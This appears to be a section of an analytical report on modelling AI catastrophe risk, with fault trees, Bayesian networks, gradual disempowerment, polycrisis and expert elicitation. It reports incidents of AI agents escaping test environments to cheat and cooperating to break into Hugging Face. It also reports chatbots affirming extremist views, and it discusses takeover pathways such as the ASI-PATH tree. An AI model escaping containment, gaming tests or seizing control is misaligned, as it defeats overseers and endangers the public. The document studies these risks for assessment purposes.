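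OpenAI also paused some of its other training, resumed it, and paused again in September after another incident. Because a developer can pause and resume repeatedly, a model of these events should not treat a pause as the end of the pathway.

Not every incident has to include an escape. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed incidents that arose from misconfigured evaluations. Such mistakes can remove a barrier that an agent would otherwise have to overcome, so human error can eliminate a stage that looks essential. In other incidents that Anthropic reported, agents did escape their test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder.

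### Chatbots and the phases of radicalisation

Tests can provide more systematic evidence than incidents. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested how ten chatbots respond to people at three supposed phases of radicalisation. In the first, "priming", the user is curious or aggrieved but does not yet hold extremist views. In "reinforcement", the user holds such views, and in "behavioural escalation", the user wants to act on them.

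ISD's analysts played the user in 180 conversations of ten prompts each, which produced 1,800 replies. For each combination of chatbot, phase and subject (antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants), two analysts held separate conversations. Both opened with the same two prompts, then followed a loose script and pressed harder where a chatbot accepted a harmful claim. They each classified every reply and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical), then discussed their disagreements.

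Nine of the chatbots were mainstream products, including ChatGPT, Claude and three "companions" designed to act as friends. The tenth was Arya, from the fringe social network Gab. Arya's average score was 4.2, so ISD analysed it separately.

| Replies by the nine mainstream chatbots | Priming | Reinforcement | Behavioural escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Clearly opposed the harmful view | 53% | 57% | 56% |
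| Affirmed it without challenge | 25% | 14% | 20% |
| Encouraged or escalated it | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The risk score hardly changed as users came closer to acting, although ISD had expected the chatbots to push back harder. The chatbots were most likely to affirm a harmful view in the earliest phase, when the user had not yet adopted extremism. Encouragement was rare throughout, but ISD's count is uncertain because its tables give 25 such replies from mainstream chatbots and its text gives 48.

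Larger changes occurred within conversations. The average risk score rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth. The score for Nomi, one of the companions, rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations Nomi adopted views it had rejected at the start. Claude's score did not rise. Part of the average increase may be due to the analysts, who pressed harder when they found a weakness.

The chatbots also moved in both directions. After a reply that affirmed the user's view without challenge, 39 per cent of the next replies did the same, but at least 21 per cent opposed it. ISD saw the 39 per cent as a sign that chatbots tend to keep a response style once they adopt it. Multi-state models use figures like these to estimate the chance of moving from one state to another.

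But combining different chatbots can produce the same pattern. Suppose that chatbot i affirms the user's view with a fixed probability pᵢ, regardless of its previous reply. If all the chatbots give the same number of replies, the share of affirming replies followed by another is:

Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

ISD's figures for pᵢ range from about 3 per cent to 49 per cent (for Nomi) and give a result of about 32 per cent. Across all nine chatbots, 20 per cent of replies affirmed the user's view. So differences between the chatbots could account for 12 of the 19 percentage points between 20 and 39 per cent, even if no chatbot's replies depended on its earlier ones.

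The study provides even less evidence about movement between the phases. ISD tested each phase in separate conversations and recruited no real users, so it could not observe anyone moving from priming to reinforcement. ISD describes the ways people encounter extremist ideas as a continuum, not as rigid stages.

### How much near misses can prove

The July 2026 incident showed that agents meant to work alone can cooperate on an attack. One incident is enough to show that this is possible, but estimating how often such an incident would lead to a catastrophe is much harder.

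As with ten years without a catastrophe, we can ask which probabilities would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, and nearly all ran on the same model, so it is more reasonable to count them as one case than as 700 independent cases. One case is evidence only against probabilities above 95 per cent, whereas 700 independent cases would be evidence against any probability above about 0.4 per cent per case.

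The test conditions also make the incident hard to generalise from. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. If that preliminary result holds up, customers would see such behaviour far less often than the incident suggests. The incident is still informative about internal testing, where a developer may deliberately remove safeguards.

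A larger incident might require steps that the agents at Hugging Face never had to take, such as resisting people trying to shut them down. METR did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm. How much restraint they showed when a test score was at stake may be a poor guide to how they would behave when the stakes are higher.

OpenAI, the company responsible, also controlled much of the evidence. It agreed on the investigation's questions with METR, but it set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged having worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

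Incidents that nobody notices are missing from the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. Such logs would make the sample of known cases less selective.

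## Can catastrophe arise from harms that accumulate and interact?

The attack on Hugging Face took three days, and investigators could name the step that led to each new level of access. Some researchers think a catastrophe could come about very differently, through many smaller harms that build up over years and make one another worse. In these accounts, no AI system has to seize power all at once. The main objection is that people would notice the harms and fight back.

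### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that small failures can combine into a disaster. He did so after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved several problems that were each fairly minor. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed. Other readings led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

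Perrow argued that we should expect such accidents in systems with two properties. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one process follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. He called even rare accidents of this kind "normal" because they result from how the system is built.

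A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in one department seldom stops the work of another. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways, so engineers can foresee most of its failures. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such a plant more dangerous, because they add parts that may interact unexpectedly.

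If Perrow is right, a list of stages will miss many accidents, because they come from combinations of failures that nobody thought to list. But his theory only explains how small failures become a large accident. It doesn't explain why people could never recover from one. Accounts of AI catastrophe that extend his reasoning to whole societies need a further argument that the harm would be irreversible.

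### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts the conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, with an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience (its ability to absorb shocks and recover) until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

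The process begins with a local disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model. It spreads to systems that depend on the model, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. The disturbance grows as it spreads, because some systems build on the faulty output of others and feedback loops return the error to its source. Beyond a critical threshold, the whole network changes abruptly. Each round of damage also leaves society less able to correct itself, so a later disturbance of the same size does more harm.

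Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, which combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights violations. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. These figures are invented and are not forecasts.

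An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of fake media have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

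This scenario is a poor illustration of the hypothesis because its trigger is too large. Kasirzadeh argues that even a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for any society. To see what the accumulated damage contributes, we would have to compare the attack's effects on a fragile society with its effects on a healthy one.

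The argument for irreversibility is also thin. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but societies largely recovered, so it is not evidence that a collapse would be irreversible. She presents irreversible collapse as a real possibility in her scenario, not a certainty, and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

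### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that does not require a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to run. People steer them deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Both kinds of influence would weaken if AI could do the same jobs better or more cheaply.

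| System | Why it needs people now | What changes as AI replaces them | The extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and buy the products. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP | Firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that don't, and money stops going mainly to workers | AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities |
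| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear with it | AI systems create, select and spread ideas, so harmful ones can survive without human followers | People cannot understand or influence the culture around them, and it may manipulate them |
| State | Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders | Taxes come from AI profits, and AI systems take over administration and policing | The state ignores its citizens or treats them as a threat |

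Competition drives the process. A company or country that refuses to hand decisions to AI may lose ground to one that does, so everyone can end up with less influence even though nobody wanted this. The systems also affect one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to lobby for weaker rules, which lets them replace more workers.

Trying to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is some of their best evidence, although an oil state still needs people to staff its army and police, and a fully automated state would not.

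The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks, so economic growth can hide the problem. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

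Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of influence "global and permanent". They think it would be permanent because the process removes the means by which people would reverse it, such as strikes, votes and revolts. This argument for irreversibility is more specific than Kasirzadeh's, but it makes the absorbing state hard to locate. The process needs no triggering event, and they leave open where the tipping points lie. They also believe that people can still intervene today.

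*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the loss of human control as a single, fixed sequence of gradual steps. Public outrage about selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer use, become unable to challenge the AI's decisions, and cannot regain control.

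### The AI polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument for an AI polycrisis into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will interact, and the result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The claim about interaction is that, if H stands for the amount of harm,

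H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

Bales expects this mainly because some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. For example, suppose a country's engineers can repair 100 failures of essential services a day, while cyberattacks cause 70 a day and accidents involving AI systems cause another 70. The engineers could keep up with either problem alone, but the two together leave 40 failures unrepaired each day, so the backlog reaches 1,200 after 30 days.

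Bales thinks society could lose capacity in four ways. First, it could run out of resources. He notes that British health services had little to spare at the peaks of COVID-19. Second, inequality could lead people who feel shut out of the elite to try to overthrow it, which would weaken the state. Third, rich people might have little reason to act because they can protect themselves, for instance by using private hospitals when public ones fail. Fourth, disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

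A weakened society could then reach catastrophe by several routes. A few people, companies or countries might gain extreme power. Competing groups might hand most important decisions to AI systems that then pursue narrow or badly chosen targets. Or AI systems might seize power, which would be easier if they already held much of it and people could no longer organise a response. Bales compares this to one explanation of why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, which is that power there was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture much of it.

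Accumulative and decisive risk aren't strict alternatives, because years of gradual damage could make a sudden takeover easier. Someone who thinks a takeover is implausible today might find it more plausible in a society already in crisis.

Bales argues that concentrated power or control by AI systems would destroy humanity's long-term potential if it persisted. He gives reasons why it might persist, including that elites could benefit from it and that any group that stopped using AI could fall behind. These reasons make a long period of control plausible, but they do not show that it would never end.

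Bales also acknowledges that harms can interact in helpful ways. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He mostly sets such effects aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is a sensible way to find dangers, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a polycrisis is, because the likelihood also depends on the helpful interactions.

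### Jedlička's criticism

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. have replaced a sudden path to catastrophe with a smooth one. His objections are mainly sociological. He thinks both accounts treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. In his reading, they include only positive feedback and omit the negative feedback that would limit the danger. He also thinks they contain too little about conflict and differences between countries.

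He describes several social mechanisms that could send the future down other paths.

| Mechanism | Example | Possible effect on AI's path |
|---|---|---|
| People act on their interpretation of events | A false rumour of bankruptcy causes a run that ruins a sound bank | Hopes and fears about AI change policy before its real effects are clear |
| Groups organise for and against a technology | English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12 | People who lose work or freedom oppose AI, while people whose living depends on it defend it |
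| Early choices become hard to undo | A British law of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks | Decisions about how to train or release models shape later systems |
| Institutions differ between countries | The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States | AI spreads at different speeds, and some countries absorb the shock better |
| People bond with machines or rebel against them | In one study, children formed strong bonds with robots at home within days | Some people campaign for AI companions, while others resist systems that limit their freedom |

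Not all of these work against gradual disempowerment. For example, a country that hands much of its administration to AI may find it difficult to reverse that choice. Strong attachment to AI companions could also weaken resistance.

Jedlička argues that social upheaval could come before the "technological singularity", a hypothetical threshold at which AI brings about a radical break with the past, because people who believe the threshold is near may act to stop AI or to speed it up. He calls this a "social singularity". People usually expect the upheaval to come with the technological singularity or after it. If it comes first, predicting superintelligence could provoke resistance that prevents it.

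He acknowledges that this framework covers only a selection of mechanisms, and that he uses historical cases as illustrations, not as proof that AI will follow the same pattern. He does not offer a systematic way to build scenarios, and he leaves it to future research to specify when each mechanism would be decisive. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

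This flexibility makes his framework hard to test, because it is compatible with backlash, calm, revolution and a long period of disempowerment. The framework shows that more futures are possible than the gradual accounts describe. But these additional futures lower the probability of catastrophe only if enough of them are safer.

### Would resistance stop the process?

Part of the criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and her scenario includes riots, rival blocs and war, although these conflicts only make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss how AI-equipped police could predict protests and shut them down. Jedlička acknowledges that they mention this possibility but thinks they give conflict too small a role.

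The best reply to the objection about feedback is that both accounts begin with negative feedback and describe how it fails. A government that mistreats its citizens now risks losing taxes and the loyalty of its soldiers, which gives it a reason to stop. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that risk. Kasirzadeh expects society's capacity for self-correction to decline, and she asks what signals would show that negative feedback is about to fail. Past examples of successful resistance do not refute either argument, because employers and rulers still needed people then.

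The disagreement is then largely about timing. Strikes and mutinies work only while employers and governments need the people taking part. Resistance could stop the process if enough people organised before they lost this leverage. Jedlička has good reasons to think they might. People can respond to predictions before the losses happen, and many of the workers under threat are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide the loss of influence until late in the process.

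Resistance in only some countries might merely delay it. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One restricts AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the second economy is about 79 per cent larger:

1.05²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰ ≈ 2.65 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.79

Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least influence. However, the first country would still be about 49 per cent richer than when it started, and its people would still have influence. For disempowerment to be global, the more powerful countries would have to overwhelm countries like the first by force or economic pressure, or tempt them to give up their restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear this but do not show that it would happen everywhere. Jedlička's strongest criticism is therefore the one about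 differences between countries, at least against the claim that disempowerment would be global.

Resistance could also cause harm. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička agrees that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, sometimes for decades. Even a revolt that succeeds in slowing AI might leave a state too weak to deal with cyberattacks or a pandemic, as in Bales's polycrisis. A model that includes resistance therefore needs at least three branches, leading to recovery, delay and greater danger.

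Nobody has good estimates for these branches, but labour disputes could provide some evidence. American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023, when studios still depended heavily on human writers. Strikes in industries where AI could already do most of the work would be more informative. If those strikers regularly won lasting protections, that would count against the claim that people lose their influence once employers can replace them.

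## How are several routes to the same harm modelled and added up?

A catastrophe could come through misuse, a takeover or years of accumulating damage, so a single estimate of the risk has to combine several routes. Engineers do this with fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. The arithmetic is short, but the result depends on whether the routes share causes and on how the modeller divides each route into steps.

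### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree, which works backwards from the harm, uses logic gates to join the events that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the events below the gate must happen. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the events are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

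The OR formula is 1 minus the probability that none of the events happens. Adding the probabilities instead would double-count cases where two of the events happen.

In the fault tree for the overflowing bath, the ruined ceiling sits above an OR gate. One input to the gate is a burst pipe, and the other is an AND gate that joins the plug, the running tap and the sponge. Engineers look for the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that cause the harm and include no unnecessary events. This tree has two, the burst pipe alone and the plug, tap and sponge together. To rule out the harm, safeguards must remove at least one event from every minimal cut set. Removing the sponge stops the bath from overflowing, but a burst pipe could still ruin the ceiling. A cut set with only one event deserves special attention because that event can cause the harm by itself.

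Cut sets can overlap. Suppose a thief steals AI models to order, so a theft happens only if there is a buyer (probability 0.5). The thief can get the model by hacking (0.2) or by bribing an employee (0.3). The two cut sets have probabilities of 10 and 15 per cent, and putting those totals into the OR formula gives 23.5 per cent. That is too high, because it treats the one buyer as two independent buyers. The correct calculation uses the buyer once:

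0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 22%

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, handles events that several routes share in this way.

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, and each of its branches has a probability that assumes everything before it has happened. The formula for any outcome is:

frequency of outcome = frequency of initiating event × product of the branch probabilities

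Suppose outsiders break into an AI company's network ten times a year, and an alarm catches 80 per cent of them. Intruders who escape the alarm have a 25 per cent chance of finding and copying the company's model. In an average year, the alarm catches eight break-ins, undetected intruders fail to copy the model 1.5 times, and they steal it 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 times. An event tree shows these three outcomes of a break-in, but it leaves out thefts by employees, which don't begin with a break-in. A fault tree for the theft would include both routes.

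### Three routes to one catastrophe

In this invented example, three routes lead to the same catastrophe. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps on its route having happened.

| Route | Probabilities of its steps | Probability of the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 4% |
| B | 0.3, 0.2 | 6% |
| C | 0.03 | 3% |

If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is:

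1 − 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.97 = 12.5%

If they are not independent, the total must still lie between the probability of the likeliest route and the sum of all three:

max(P(A), P(B), P(C)) ≤ P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

The total here ranges from 6 per cent if A and C succeed only in cases where B succeeds too, to 13 per cent if no two routes can succeed together. A mistake about one step can move the total outside this range. If the second step of route B has a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total for independent routes rises to 18 per cent.

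Blocking route A completely leaves a total risk of 8.8 per cent, which is most of the original risk. Blocking B leaves 6.9 per cent and blocking C leaves 9.8 per cent.

These figures assume that all three routes can be under way at once. An attacker may have to choose one, for example because a failed attempt would expose them. SaferAI's method has a separate "CHOICE" gate for this. Suppose each percentage in the table is the chance that an attacker who tries that route succeeds. An attacker who picks the best route, B, then succeeds 6 per cent of the time. Blocking A doesn't change this figure, and blocking B only reduces it to 4 per cent, because the attacker switches to A.

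The calculation also covers only the routes that someone thought of. Modellers can add a "leak", the probability that the harm occurs in some way the model omits. A leak of 5 per cent would raise the total for independent routes from 12.5 to 16.8 per cent. SaferAI set its leak to zero for simplicity but acknowledged that it had not included every route.

### Common causes and Bayesian networks

Now suppose that all three routes require the same condition, which has a probability of 0.5, and that the overall probability of each route stays the same. When the condition is present, the routes must then have probabilities of 8, 12 and 6 per cent. If they are otherwise independent, the total is:

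0.5 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.94) = 11.9%

The total is slightly lower than for fully independent routes because the successes now overlap more.

| | Independent routes | Routes with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one route succeeds | 12.5% | 11.9% |
| Two or more succeed | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| At least one succeeds after A is blocked | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Route A succeeds, if C has succeeded | 4% | 8% |

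Modelling the common cause hardly changes the total, but it may change which policy is best. Halving the probability of that cause halves the total, to 6.0 per cent, whereas blocking B, the most dangerous route, would leave it at 6.8 per cent. An assessor who modelled the routes separately would miss the option of targeting the common cause.

If the original estimates of 4, 6 and 3 per cent were made on the assumption that the common condition holds, the assessor must multiply the 12.5 per cent by 0.5, which gives about 6.2 per cent.

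Ignoring common causes slightly overstated the risk from the three routes, but at an AND gate it understates the risk. Suppose a harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 1 per cent of the time. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a single fault that disables both, they fail together about 5.3 per cent of the time, which is about five times as often.

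Bayesian networks were designed for such dependencies. Each node is an event or a quantity, and arrows run to it from its "parents", the nodes that influence it directly. The modeller gives each node a probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete set of values is then the product over all nodes:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

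In the example, the common cause would be a parent of all three routes. Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If route C succeeds, the common cause must be present, so the probability of route A doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. In the model with independent routes, C's success would not change the probability of route A.

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network, like the trees, cannot directly represent feedback or a return to an earlier state.

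### The dispute over multiplying stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25 per cent. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, which uses this as its main example, says a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. The more likely error was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each remaining one.

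The same effect occurs in exams. Suppose half the students have prepared and pass each exam with a probability of 0.9, while the others pass with a probability of 0.1. A random student has a 50 per cent chance of passing any one exam. About 27 per cent of students will pass all six exams, compared with 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶) if the results were independent. Preparation is a common cause of the results, so a student who has passed five exams has almost certainly prepared and has about a 90 per cent chance of passing the sixth.

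Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called this way of estimating "a doomed methodology". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply by the blogger jefftk (2016), reproduces his criticisms in full. He argues that people forget to assume the earlier stages have happened, or try to but adjust their estimates too little, and that they overlook other ways of reaching a stage. In his view, they also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely, which gives a sceptic a motive to lengthen the list.

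Multiplying the estimates is still valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The dispute is about whether people can make such estimates well, and whether every stage is necessary.

Yudkowsky had singled out jefftk's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. jefftk replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had gone well, and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He agreed that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after several surprises, and called this "a real downside", but he thought listing the steps was still better than guessing the total. He gave the example of businesses, which he said routinely multiply estimates for successive steps to predict how many people will reach the last one, and do fairly well. He also said that two bad examples were not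 enough to tell whether the method usually helps or harms.

Another blog post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), claims that the method systematically gives answers that are too low, mainly because estimates for different stages depend on the same underlying beliefs. For example, someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps may think both that AI systems will be hard to control and that they could take over quickly. If AI systems do prove hard to control, that supports the person's whole outlook, so a sceptic should then raise their estimate for a quick takeover. The post found signs of this pattern among reviewers of Carlsmith's premises but warned readers to put almost no trust in its statistics.

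Averaging each stage separately is risky when experts' estimates are correlated across stages, although the correlation does not prove that any one expert's answer is too low. Suppose one expert gives two stages probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, while another gives 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging each stage first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 81 and 1 per cent, which average 41 per cent. SaferAI guards against this problem by taking all the estimates in each run of its calculation from the same expert.

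Other writers, including Sotala, stress that there are many routes to catastrophe. Nate Soares has argued that a good outcome requires several things to go right, so any one failure could be enough for disaster. If they are right, a model with a single chain of stages understates the risk, even with careful estimates for each stage.

A long list of routes can mislead just as badly. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes produces a very high total. If 20 independent routes each have a true probability of 1 per cent, the total is 18 per cent, but estimating each at 5 per cent raises it to 64 per cent. In a list of required steps, underestimating each step by the same amount makes the total too low. If 20 steps each have a true probability of 99 per cent, the chance that all of them happen is 82 per cent, but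 estimating each at 95 per cent reduces it to 36 per cent. The post adds that people rarely do this sum for routes and usually just call the case "disjunctive", which leaves readers with no figures to check.

The two errors mirror each other, because avoiding a catastrophe means avoiding it on every route. An argument that survival requires 20 things to go right is also a multiple-stage argument, so the same three criticisms apply to it. Neither side can therefore make its case by counting steps or routes. Both need to establish whether each step is necessary, whether the routes overlap, and whether the estimates allow for what the earlier steps would reveal.

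### Trees for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, built a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It covers catastrophes in which an AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent and then seizes control. An AND gate joins six conditions:

- superintelligence of this kind is possible
- people build the early system that starts improving itself
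- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

All six are necessary within this scenario, but the tree does not put them in a fixed order. Some of them have several possible routes. For example, people could build the early system from a new design, by copying a human brain into software, or in some other way. Copying a brain has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning the brain, converting the scan into a digital form and running a simulation.

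In two places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use, so they drew one labelled "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in at the start, including stable goals and openness to later training. An AND gate is correct if any one measure is enough for safety, since all four must then fail, while an OR gate is correct if all four are needed, since one failure is then sufficient. If each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.5, the probability that safety fails is about 6 per cent with an AND gate and 94 per cent with an OR gate. Experts could therefore learn more by finding out which gate is correct than by spending years refining the four estimates.

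Barrett and Baum suggested giving each gate a probability, but they assigned no numbers because that would have required much more research. They also added decisions that could reduce the risk, such as setting up boards to review dangerous research. A decision may affect some routes more than others. For instance, a review board might easily spot a large project to imitate parts of the brain but miss an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

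Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a 2021 project, went beyond this one scenario and mapped how the main claims in debates about AI risk depend on one another. In one group of outcomes, an AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage and uses it catastrophically. In the other, nobody gains such an advantage, but people still lose control, for example because many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want. The groups are mutually exclusive by definition, so their probabilities can be added.

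The pace of AI progress is a common cause in this model. Faster progress leaves less time to correct systems that misbehave, increases the lead of the most advanced project and makes society more dependent on AI. But it also makes one project more likely to gain a decisive advantage, which can make the outcomes without such an advantage less likely. Slowing progress could therefore shift some of the risk towards those outcomes as well as reducing the total.

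The researchers considered their model's logic too binary because it could not represent recovery from a temporary loss of control, or a world in which some advanced AI systems are safe and others are not. When they published this part of the model, they were still planning how to collect experts' estimates for it.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this approach does not transfer well to AI systems, which are hard to divide into parts with separate functions and may behave differently after further training. In their method, assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning, for example, one order of magnitude, and record their reasons.

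SaferAI quotes the formula that they suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

This is a fixed sequence of three steps, so other routes need their own formulas. Multiplying the bands also widens them. If an assessor knows each of the three values only to within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of 1,000. An estimate that rough is still useful for separating a one-in-ten risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not for comparing two similar risks.

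Some researchers have studied narrower questions. According to SaferAI, Halstead and Righetti (2025) asked how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measured the cost, rather than the probability, of each step of a cyberattack to find which steps AI makes much cheaper.

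SaferAI's own models are more detailed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

As in Kempkey and colleagues' formula for terrorism, increases in several factors multiply.

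To find the probability that an attack succeeds, the team divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining access and moving through a network, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. The team noted that real attackers may change the order, repeat a tactic or leave one out. The order does not affect the result of the multiplication, as with Carlsmith's premises, but the models assume that an attack succeeds only if every included tactic does.

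The tactics share a common cause, a node for the AI's score on tests of hacking skill. This node influences many of the estimates, so a more capable AI can make several steps easier at once. The models omit other dependencies. For example, more people will probably attempt attacks if attacks succeed more often, but the models do not connect these two factors.

Branching is largely missing too. Under SaferAI's method, modellers are told to avoid steps whose outcomes would send an attacker down different paths. They can include alternative techniques within a tactic, but the whole attack remains a single route. This keeps the number of estimates manageable, but it also makes the nine models hard to add together, because one attack can feed another. For example, some criminals steal passwords and sell them to gangs that hold companies' data to ransom. Adding the damage from both attacks could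 count the same losses twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models in future.

### Where the numbers come from

The baseline figures describe attacks without useful help from AI. The team took them from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and press reports, and one specialist reviewed each model. The data are selected on the outcome, because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

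No comparable data exist for the effect of AI, so the team asked experts to estimate it. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine of the 43 specialists approached estimated how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a full set would be 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a reason. The team then discussed the results with the experts and let them revise their answers. It combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges.

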